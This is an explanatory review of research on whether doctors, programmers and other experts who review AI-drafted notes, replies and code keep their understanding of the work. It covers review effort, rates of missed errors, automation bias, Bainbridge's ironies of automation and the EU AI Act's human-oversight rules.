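# Whether human review of AI-drafted work preserves expert understanding

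## What is at stake when experts review instead of write?

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft much professional work, including doctors' notes, patent applications, reports and computer code. An expert then reads the draft, corrects it and approves it. This saves the expert some writing and keeps a qualified person in charge. Researchers in medicine, law, software and psychology have begun to study whether the expert continues to understand the work as well as someone who wrote it.

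One example from medicine is the AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's note. Mara Gordon, a family physician in Camden, New Jersey, described using one in NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026). If the patient agrees, Gordon records the visit with a phone app. Speech recognition produces a transcript that separates the speakers. A language model then turns this into a note in the usual medical format, covering what the patient reported, what the examination found and how the doctor reached a decision.

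One of Gordon's recent patients had metastatic cancer but did not believe it. Gordon, the oncologist and the surgeon had each gone over the diagnosis with him more than once. Gordon had also called the patient's spouse, with the patient's permission. The scribe's draft left all of this out and simply recorded a misdiagnosis.

Gordon caught the mistake, but writing the note from scratch would have meant putting the patient's state of mind into words. Gordon would have had to decide whether it was a misunderstanding, distrust of the doctors, or a refusal to take in terrible news, each of which calls for a different next visit. Enrico Coiera and David Fraile-Navarro are referring to this kind of work when they call the clinical note a "cognitive artifact". In their editorial *AI Scribes* (2026), they argue that a clinician who summarizes a case is sorting what matters from what doesn't and testing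 hypotheses along the way. When a draft is already on the screen, that sorting has been done. The doctor is no longer asking what happened, only whether the draft is right, and can answer that one sentence at a time.

An obvious reply is that typing isn't thinking. Ursin and Salloch (2026) acknowledge in *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* that less clerical work could leave doctors more attention for listening and diagnosis, though they also warn that doctors may turn from authors into editors. (Gordon likes the scribe mainly because it allows eye contact.) Doctors have edited other people's drafts before, since some practices employ human scribes. Ursin and Salloch worry about losing the productive parts of note-writing: pulling information together, committing to a provisional assessment, and noticing what one still doesn't know. Older dictation software removes the typing,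 but the doctor still composes the note aloud. An ambient scribe, as the review *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* describes it, works from the captured conversation, and the doctor first sees the note as a finished draft.

Gordon's note is an AI draft, meaning text, documentation or code that a language model produces for a person to check, change and approve. Review means reading such a draft, checking it against its sources or purpose, correcting it, and accepting or rejecting it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can spoil a review.

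Knowledge of the work is what a reviewer knows about one particular document, case or program, including what it contains, how it works and why. Gordon's grasp of this man's situation is an example. Unaided skill is how well a reviewer does a kind of task when no AI is available. For Gordon, that includes writing up the next patient with a dead phone.

A finished note doesn't show how well the doctor understands the patient, or how well the doctor would write the next note alone. Suppose the scribe had got everything right, and the draft recorded that the patient had metastatic cancer, had heard so from three doctors and did not accept it. An auditor who checked it against the recording would find nothing to fix. Gordon, running late, skims the note and signs it. Two days later the oncologist calls to ask whether the man doubted the test results or couldn't bear to discuss them, and Gordon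 can add little to what the chart says. Another doctor might write a poor note and still be able to answer every question about the patient.

Medicine is a mild case because Gordon was in the room. A doctor who never opened the note would still have met the patient. A programmer who approves code that a model wrote overnight may have only the code and the original request to work from, so review is their main chance to learn about the work.

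### Why the understanding matters

One reason the reviewer's knowledge matters is that the document may not be good, and it takes knowledge to see that. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran recorded and scripted consultations, with no real patients, through three commercial AI scribes. In one consultation, the clinician proposes a thumb splint, then immediately switches to a wrist brace. Two of the products recorded the splint as applied. In another, conducted by telephone, the clinician says they would normally examine the patient at this point but can't. The resulting note included a physical examination, with a description of the rash.

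Neither note looks wrong on the page, because doctors apply splints and look at rashes every day. To notice the error, a reader has to remember the consultation or check the recording, which most scribe systems delete after a set period, according to NPR. Fox and colleagues observe that the usual reassurance about these products is that a clinician signs every note. They did not test what a signing clinician would catch, but a signature can add safety only if the person signing knows something that the draft got wrong. Eileen Kim, a physician and clinical informatics specialist at the University of California San Diego, told NPR that overburdened doctors lack the time to review everything, and that other AI tools then read the flawed notes and spread the mistakes.

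Understanding also matters when the AI fails and a person has to take over. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro ask how care adapts when an AI scribe stops working, and what happens when a cloud-based service changes or disappears. The simplest failure is an outage, but a draft can also be so far off that repairing it takes longer than starting again. This is most likely with unusual cases, such as a patient who rejects his own diagnosis, so the reviewer has to write the whole note for a case that is harder than average. Knowing the case helps, and so does having written such notes before.

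Experts who review instead of write still have to answer for the result. Patients, colleagues and sometimes courts ask doctors to explain their decisions. Ursin and Salloch compare doctors who write alone, doctors with human scribes and doctors with AI scribes. The physicians remain responsible in all three arrangements, but they put together different amounts of the record. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on the limits of human review, describes the worst outcome with the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone". A person in a moral crumple zone takes the blame for a system over which they had no meaningful control, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. A reviewer who cannot explain the document they signed is close to that position, even if the document is correct.

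### Bainbridge's ironies

These worries are much older than language models. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave them their classic form in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft flight decks. Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable will automate everything possible, leaving the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

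Taking over the controls requires skill that fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years only watching the controls may have become a novice again. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, since people most easily recall what they use often. That knowledge develops only through use, with feedback on what worked, so classroom teaching can't replace practice. Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day.

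Bainbridge separated this lasting knowledge from an operator's picture of what the plant is doing right now. Manual operators came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build that picture. A person who has only been standing by doesn't have it, and has to act quickly on very little information. The distinction is close to the one between unaided skill and knowledge of the work, and automation threatens both.

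People monitoring an automated system cannot keep their attention for long on a display where almost nothing happens. Managers sometimes try to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but Bainbridge notes that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A signature at the bottom of an AI-drafted note may likewise be given without close reading. Bainbridge also saw a deeper difficulty, which is that owners install the computer because it makes these decisions better than a person, then ask a person to check them. She called this task impossible because, if the computer works faster and weighs more factors than anyone can follow, the person can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable.

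Automation leaves people to monitor the system and handle the rare hard cases, but it takes away the daily practice that prepared them for both. The effect may take a generation to appear. The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge feared that the systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for part of each shift, or giving them time on a simulator. She concluded that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

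How much of this applies to documents is debatable. A medical note doesn't get worse while the doctor thinks about it. Bainbridge found people impressive at solving problems without time pressure, and a reviewer with a quiet hour is much better placed than a pilot with ten seconds. Today's scribes also make mistakes often enough to keep a doctor like Gordon alert, and every correction is a little practice. Better drafts would weaken that defense, because reviewers, like control room operators, would go long stretches with nothing to fix. Bainbridge's point about generations seems to transfer most directly. A trainee who has had a scribe from the first day reviews notes without the experience a doctor gains from writing them for twenty years.

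### What the rules assume

Lawmakers have made human review part of AI regulation. The main example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, whose Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes certain uses of AI in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, as well as AI in some regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The design must enable them to understand what the system can and cannot do, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

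People who are aware of a bias may still fail to resist it. Article 14 also mostly requires overseers to understand the AI system. Its duty to interpret output correctly comes closest to requiring knowledge of the work. An overseer could know the software's weaknesses well and still know little about the patient, the applicant or the program in question.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring or credit assessment, moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, Article 14 will apply from August 2, 2028.

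Many drafting tools will remain outside it even then. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that an AI medical device counts as high-risk only if the law requires an outside body to assess it. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro point out that many scribes avoid being classified as medical devices at all. Britain, which is outside the EU, has a similar gap. In *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, Stanciuc (2026) counted 27 scribes in use in the public health service, none regulated as medical devices. The main safeguard for tools like these is the professional who signs the draft.

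Whether the safeguard comes from a statute or from professional habit, it assumes, as Naito spells out, that reviewers remain able to scrutinize what they approve, however much there is to approve. This raises the questions of how much work an adequate review takes and what reviewers miss when they do less. Volume is also a concern, since a model can produce drafts faster than anyone can read them. Another question is whether people who check and approve a piece of work end up knowing what its author would have known, and whether they could still have written it themselves.

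## How much effort does it take to review an AI draft?

Translators were correcting machine output long before doctors were, and researchers who study them have a useful way of dividing the effort into three parts. *Estimating post-editing effort* (2019) credits this division to Krings, a scholar of translation. Temporal effort is the time the correction takes. Technical effort consists of deleting, inserting and moving words. Cognitive effort is the mental work of noticing a problem and deciding what to do about it.

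Correcting a machine's draft can reduce some measures of effort while increasing others. In *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021), translators who corrected a machine translation took 63% less time than when they translated from scratch, and pressed 59% fewer keys. They also paused 63% less often, but their average pause was 12% longer. If pauses are a fair sign of thinking, the translators had fewer but slightly harder problems to solve, though they may have spent part of each pause reading the machine translation.

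Time is the easiest measure of effort to understand, but a fast review can be skilled or careless, and a slow one can include interruptions such as a phone call. Changes are easy for a computer to count. *Time Is Effort* (2025) describes how researchers log keystrokes or calculate an edit distance, which is roughly the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the draft from the final text. But *Translator2Vec* (2019) cites earlier evidence that such counts are a poor guide to mental effort. A doctor who changes "due to" to "likely due to" adds only one word but may have thought hard about how certain the diagnosis is.

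Edit counts are least informative when they are zero, because a doctor who checks every line of a draft and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who never looked. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) includes edit data for 960 notes that an AI scribe drafted at the University of California, Davis. Doctors left 14.9% of them unchanged. The doctors also assessed a sample of 356 drafts and found a potentially serious error in 5.3%. Some of the unchanged notes were probably fine, but the counts don't show which ones a doctor had checked.

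Mental effort is the hardest kind to measure. Researchers mostly infer it from pauses or ask people how demanding the work felt. A reviewer who reports less strain may have had an easier task or may have stopped doing part of it.

### When does a draft save time?

A draft saves time only if reading it, checking it against its sources and correcting it take less total time than writing the document from scratch.

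A doctor might need three minutes to answer a patient's message, including a look at the chart. With an AI draft, the doctor might spend 30 seconds reading it, 45 seconds checking it against the chart and 45 seconds correcting it, which adds up to two minutes and saves one. But if the draft missed the point of the message and took two minutes to correct, the total would be three minutes and 15 seconds, which is longer than answering without the draft.

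But the doctor can't know that without reading the draft, so even a rejected draft takes 30 seconds. Suppose ten messages come with drafts and the doctor uses two. Those two save two minutes in total, but reading the other eight wastes four. At these speeds, the doctor has to use more than one draft in three to save time overall. Some messages, such as thank-yous, need no answer. If 40 of those come with drafts, and each draft takes five seconds to dismiss, the doctor loses another three minutes and 20 seconds.

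Skipping the checking is the quickest way to save time with an AI draft. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who receive an AI draft of a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the companies' filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst spends 28 fewer minutes on the brief but sends out two wrong figures that someone will have to deal with.

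Lijo suggests dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors in every hundred tasks, the result is 600 minutes per error, so the tool is worth using only if an undetected error takes less than ten hours to fix. That may be true of a wrong color on a slide but may well not be true of a wrong dose.

Review also limits how much time even a perfect draft can save. *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, estimated that experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. From those figures, Lijo calculates that a person who reviewed everything could work at most 3.6 times as fast with GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, however good its drafts were. OpenAI's announcement had described the models as roughly 100 times faster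 than experts, but that figure left out review time. When Patwardhan and colleagues included the time to review the work and redo what wasn't good enough, GPT-5's speedup fell to between 1.12 and 1.39 times. Work from today's models would need less redoing, but the limit stays the same unless review gets faster. The limit could be lower in practice, because the experts were only grading the work, and people may review more slowly when they have to put their names to it.

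### Replies to patients

Researchers have tested the break-even condition most often on messages from patients. Many clinics let patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and the record system can show a draft reply next to each message. The clinician clicks to start from the draft or a blank page, and the system logs the times.

Two California hospitals tested GPT-4 drafts of replies to patient messages in 2023. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 Stanford clinicians during a five-week pilot and compared the results with an earlier five weeks for the same clinicians. When a draft was available, clinicians started from it 20% of the time on average. A reply took 260 seconds before the pilot and 268 during it, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the 73 clinicians who answered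 surveys before and after the pilot reported that their mental load fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale.

It's odd that the drafts seemed to help so much when clinicians left four out of five unused. Perhaps a draft is useful even when the clinician doesn't click on it, because it suggests what to say. The study had no comparison group, so the improvement could also reflect who chose to answer the surveys or the novelty of the tool.

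Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, randomly assigned 52 volunteers at the University of California San Diego to get AI drafts either immediately or three weeks later, and tracked 70 colleagues who never got them. Across 10,679 replies, having drafts raised reading time by 21.8%. In the group that started immediately, median reading time rose from 26 seconds to 31. Writing time fell by 5.9%, about four seconds on a typical reply, though this decrease could be due to chance. Replies grew 17.9% longer.

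The researchers printed some of the drafts next to the replies that doctors sent. For a patient with a sore elbow, the draft suggested a possible x-ray or physical therapy. The doctor kept only a sentence about a knee that had gotten better, and explained that an examination should come first because x-rays were unlikely to show much unless there had been an injury. In another reply, the doctor kept all the pleasantries, including good wishes for a trip to Thailand, but replaced the advice about a prescription with a question about the dose and its side effects, so the draft saved some typing but very little medical work.

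Unneeded drafts were a large part of the problem in New York. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) covers 75 healthcare professionals at a large health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The system drafted a reply to every message, but 80% of the messages never got a reply. When clinicians did reply, they used 19.4% of the drafts they were shown. Better instructions to the model had raised that figure from 12% to 20%, but the doctor in the invented example would still be losing time.

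Replies that started from a draft went out faster, in a median of 331 seconds compared with 355 seconds for other replies, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. However, clinicians chose which drafts to use and may have picked those for easy messages. The university also says that the time clinicians spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often canceled out the gain.

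Other hospitals have had similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings across 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

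### What the Dartmouth study measured

A 2026 Dartmouth study drew on 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians. The university's announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, says physicians may spend more time editing AI replies than writing their own. But the researchers inferred the editing effort by comparing texts, without timing physicians or watching them edit.

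*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated editing effort by comparing AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written without any draft. The study used about 144,000 conversations to train models and three sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages to test them. For each test message, another language model looked for each of the clinician's sentences in the AI draft. A sentence with no match counted as something the clinician would have to add, and leftover material in the draft counted as something to delete.

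The final score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision (*P*) is the share of the draft that matches the clinician's reply and recall (*R*) is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft covers. A draft therefore scores well only if it contains most of what the clinician wanted and little else. The best models scored 0.25 to 0.26, and the researchers conclude that using them would cut editing by 25–26%.

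One clinician's reply scored only 0.24 when used as the draft for another clinician, so by this measure it would need about as much rewriting as the best AI draft. Much of the expected editing must therefore come from differences in taste and judgment between clinicians. A busy doctor might well send a colleague's good answer unchanged, so the score probably overstates how much clinicians would edit.

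It may also understate how hard some changes are, because it gives additions and deletions the same weight. Dartmouth describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and wrote in about constant nausea. The AI reply suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet. A physician instead asked whether she might be pregnant. The question is short, but the physician had to think of it. Seegmiller and colleagues found that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions did so in 2%.

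The team plans to measure actual editing time in future work. For now, the best available estimate of the break-even point is a guess by co-author Tim Burdick, a family physician, who told Dartmouth that drafts will help substantially once doctors have to edit less than 30% of the content.

### Notes from recorded visits

Doctors seem to change less when the draft is a note from a visit they have just had. In the Davis data, Taylor and colleagues found that doctors changed a median of 9% of the words. Some physicians changed 1.9% of the words on average, and others as much as 69.3%. Specialty accounts for part of this variation. The median was about 8% in family practice and 34% among ear, nose and throat doctors, though the second figure comes from only 21 notes.

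Clinicians who edit AI-drafted notes mostly change the medical content, not the style. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 notes edited by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. They sorted the edits into 713 passages, of which 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and 26% diagnoses. Only about 7% involved tone or how certain the note sounded. In one illustration, a draft has a patient taking "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra twice a day, and the clinician changes it to 500 milligrams. Someone who knows the right dose can make that change in a few keystrokes. Guo and colleagues didn't check whether the clinicians' versions were correct or measure how long the editing took.

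Drafts can also need more additions than corrections. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, the median draft had 168 words. Doctors added a median of 50 words and deleted none. The researchers estimated reading time from an assumed reading speed, which gives about 45 seconds a note. That estimate doesn't include time to check whether the draft left out something the patient said.

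*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies of AI documentation, points out that direct measurements are rare. It cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. The notes were different, so the comparison with 45 seconds is loose, but it suggests that reading is a small part of the job.

AI scribes can still save time overall, because writing a note by hand also takes time. O'Kane and colleagues found that before-and-after studies generally reported less time per note, though most had no control group. A trial comparing two commercial scribes with usual care found only modest changes, and only one scribe did better than usual care. Effort also depends on the kind of patient. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians who had more complicated diagnoses to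 reason through, and more scrutiny from billing departments and lawyers, reported working harder on their drafts. Some used the AI only for the sections they trusted.

### Emergency discharge notes

The clearest time saving comes from a hospital in Seoul. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) tested Y-KNOT-EDN, a small model they had trained on the hospital's own emergency cases. It drafts the note that sums up a patient's visit when they go home. Six emergency physicians first wrote notes for 50 past cases without the model. An hour later, they wrote notes for the same cases in a new order, starting from the model's drafts. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32.0.

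The order of the sessions probably made the drafts easier to review. The physicians had already worked through each case and written a note about it before they saw the draft, so they knew what it should contain. Song and colleagues acknowledge that memory and practice may explain part of the saving. In real life, the physician would know the patient from treating them but wouldn't have already written a note.

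The faster notes were at least as good. Three other physicians, who didn't know how each note was written, rated completeness on a five-point scale, giving the handwritten notes 4.03 and the edited drafts 4.23. Unedited drafts scored 4.34, so editing made the notes slightly less complete, but also more concise.

The researchers then audited the 50 drafts for errors. Six left something out, but the physicians' handwritten notes had left out the same items in 21 of 36 instances, so the researchers judged these omissions minor. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, and all but the least experienced of the six physicians deleted the description. A single invented passage is far too little to estimate how many errors reviewers catch. That requires a simulation designed for the purpose.

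### Do people edit AI text less carefully?

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized experiment comparing how people edit AI-written and human-written abstracts, the short summaries at the top of research papers. They recruited 300 people with a background in computer science, 297 of whom gave usable responses. Each person polished three abstracts for an imaginary conference, with excerpts from the paper alongside. Some people received the original abstracts, while others received versions that GPT-4o had written from the same papers. Only some participants were told the source. They earned $15, plus another $15 if at least two of three reviewers accepted an abstract picked at random from their three.

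People who didn't know the source of an abstract changed an average of 245 characters if it was written by AI and 310 if it was written by a human. For people who knew the source, the averages were 210 and 248, a difference that could be due to chance. When the source was hidden, people with doctorates edited the AI-written abstracts more heavily than the human-written ones.

The gap in editing was clearest among people who hadn't been told that a machine was involved, so carelessness about AI text or misplaced trust in machines probably doesn't explain it. These people rated the AI abstracts as easier to read, and people changed an abstract less if they found it readable. Reviewers accepted 71% of the AI abstracts and 73% of the others, so the AI versions may simply have needed less work.

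On the other hand, fluent prose may lead people to stop checking too soon. The doctoral result would fit this explanation if experience helps readers notice problems in fluent prose. The experiment can't settle the question because it counted changes and did not test whether people caught factual errors. An editor who checked every claim against the excerpts could have made as many changes as one who only fixed commas.

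### What makes review cheap or expensive

Review takes the least effort when the reviewer already knows what the document should contain. The physicians in Seoul had this knowledge, as does a doctor who has just seen the patient. A programmer reviewing code they didn't write must first learn what it should do.

Review also takes less effort when the source is easy to check. An analyst can check a figure against a company filing in a minute if the draft links to the right page. Checking whether a patient really said that the pain began on Tuesday may mean listening to the recording or calling the patient. Omissions take more effort to find than false statements because the reviewer has to go through the source and work out what the draft should have included, rather than check a given statement against it.

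Routine documents are easier to review than personal ones. A discharge note follows a fixed format, and physicians at one hospital write it in much the same way. A reply to a worried patient has many acceptable versions, and the clinician may rewrite a decent draft because it doesn't sound like them. Reviewing even a perfect draft wastes time if the patient didn't need a reply.

Better models will reduce the effort, but perhaps by less than their test scores suggest. Lijo modeled how long a reviewer should keep checking if they weigh their time against the harm of a missed error. In the model, cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% saves as much checking time as cutting it from 1% to 0.1%, provided that errors are harmful enough to be worth looking for. If finding an existing error takes five minutes on average, each tenfold reduction saves about 11.5 minutes. The result is theoretical, and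 Lijo tested it on only one reviewer, an AI that tended to check everything or nothing.

At some point the drafts may be good enough that checking them is no longer worth the time. In one of Lijo's examples, where a missed error wastes ten hours, that happens when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. But the only way to know that a model has reached that level is to check its work. To be 95% confident, someone would have to review 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

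## How many errors get past the reviewer?

A reviewer's detection rate is the share of the errors in a draft that the reviewer finds and corrects. To measure it, researchers need to know where the errors are, and the simplest way is to plant them. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025) reports a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained a planted error, and the physicians could edit each reply before "sending" it.

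Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes all four flawed drafts. One misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

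PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed the errors in two-thirds of four faulty drafts on average, and that only one physician corrected all four. Of the physicians, 90% said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use. Each error got past 13 to 15 of the 20, according to Epocrates, a medical reference service.

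Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without changing a word. So for every error, at least four others edited the draft but left the error in.

The study was small, and the physicians didn't know the patients and couldn't harm them. It also had no comparison group of physicians who answered the same messages without a draft. They might also have given the old vaccination advice or mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug. The study therefore measured how often physicians failed to correct a bad draft, but not how many of those mistakes they would have made without one.

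Programmers did only slightly better in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 36 people completed short tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent produced code that passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants fixed these defects in 28 of 71 cases (39%), even though the instructions had explained that the checks covered only basic functions. After most of the failures, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

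The detection rate varied from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so no single figure applies to reviewers in general. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

People also miss errors in work that a machine didn't write. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw the experimenters had inserted.

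### Errors in real notes

Planted errors show what reviewers miss, but not how often real drafts contain errors. The Davis pilot offers an estimate of that rate. Over two months in 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. Taylor and colleagues asked them to look for problems in some of their own drafts and rate, from 0 to 5, how much harm each problem could do if left uncorrected.

The physicians rated 356 drafts and had no concerns about 68% of them. In 18% of the drafts, the scribe left out something the physician would have included. It invented something in 11.5%, and in 9.3% it mistakenly included something from the visit or attributed it to the wrong person. About 1% showed bias.

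Most of the problems were minor, such as an irrelevant remark about the patient's ability to use a computer. But 19 drafts (5.3%) contained a potentially serious error, rated four or five. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which was not the plan. Another wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes, and another left out the patient's account of weight loss and fatigue. If the other drafts had the same error rate, about 400 of the 7,545 contained such an error.

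The pilot cannot show how many of those errors reached the patient's record. The physicians found them while filling in a survey about errors, typically within four hours of the visit, and Taylor and colleagues didn't check the signed notes against a recording. The count leaves out any error the physician overlooked, so the true rate may be higher. On the other hand, the physicians were volunteers who mostly rated fewer notes than the team had requested, and they may have picked the more interesting ones.

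In ordinary use, some doctors correct much less than these figures suggest they should. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who use AI scribes, found that 41% correct nearly all their notes while 16% correct a tenth or fewer. Some of the second group may have better software or easier patients. About half of the users considered the errors insignificant or minor, so others in the group may notice errors but leave them uncorrected.

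### The speech-recognition result

The most encouraging evidence for review comes from an older technology, speech recognition. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) followed 217 notes that doctors dictated in 2016. They compared each version of a note with the original audio and looked for clinically significant errors, ones that could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note. They found at least one such error in 63.6% of the software's transcripts and in 7.8% of the notes the doctors had signed.

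O'Kane and colleagues cite this result as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference. It does, but doctors accounted for only a small part of the improvement. Professional transcriptionists edited the notes first and brought the figure down to 14.7%. They reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 91%, from 468 to 41. The doctors then reduced it by about half, from 41 to 21. The transcriptionists had already fixed the easier errors, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. However, a doctor with an AI scribe usually has no transcriptionist to edit the notes first.

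Many speech-recognition errors are also easy to see. In one transcript, "follow up in 3 to 5 days" became "neck veins are evaluated". A reader who knows nothing about the patient can tell that something went wrong, and the doctor who dictated the note remembers composing the sentence. A language model, by contrast, selects what to include and writes its own sentences, which nearly always make sense.

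Some of the speech-recognition errors also left text that made sense. One doctor prescribed oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", leaving what looked like an ordinary instruction to take the drug every four hours, and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor restored the missing words. Language models rarely produce gibberish, so a larger share of their errors probably resembles this one.

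Zhou and colleagues also found 16 signed notes that still contained the question marks and blanks transcriptionists use for words they can't make out. The doctors were supposed to fill these in, so they probably hadn't read those notes properly.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is one explanation. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors who received unaltered suggestions. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

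Part of that gap may not be due to bias, because the second group had good advice and the first group often didn't. A fairer test would compare doctors who get bad advice with doctors who get none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of this kind, in which wrong AI recommendations reduced the accuracy of 223 health professionals to significantly below their baseline.

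Expertise offers some protection against AI errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right, but still less than half (45.5%) when it was wrong.

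Fluent wording may make a wrong draft more persuasive. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, surveyed people's trust in a machine translation system after they saw good translations mixed with bad ones. People reacted strongly to translations that were clumsy but accurate, and were much less concerned about those that read smoothly but had the wrong meaning. This pilot study measured trust and did not test whether people find errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that the confident style of language models worsens automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

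Fluency can't fully explain why reviewers miss errors, because people also leave obvious ones in place. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) reports that journalists, including professionals, filmed AI-written video scripts without fixing phrases that the AI had made up. The journalists seemed to assume that the AI was the expert, even though they had the expertise themselves.

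When a draft leaves something out, the reader has no odd sentence to notice, and omissions are common. O'Kane and colleagues report that scribes invented about 1.5% of the sentences in their notes but left out about 3.5% of the sentences in the transcripts, although a larger share of the inventions could cause major harm. According to *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, the most frequent omissions were patients' symptoms, normal findings, and social or psychological context such as stress. Gordon's draft left out that the patient didn't believe the diagnosis, an omission that fits the last category.

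In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI review tools. The best tool caught 71 errors, and all the tools together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Human reviewers may do better, particularly if they remember the consultation. Biro's simulation included only four errors, but physicians overlooked the misspelled drug about as often as the missing warnings, so it gives no sign that omissions were harder to catch.

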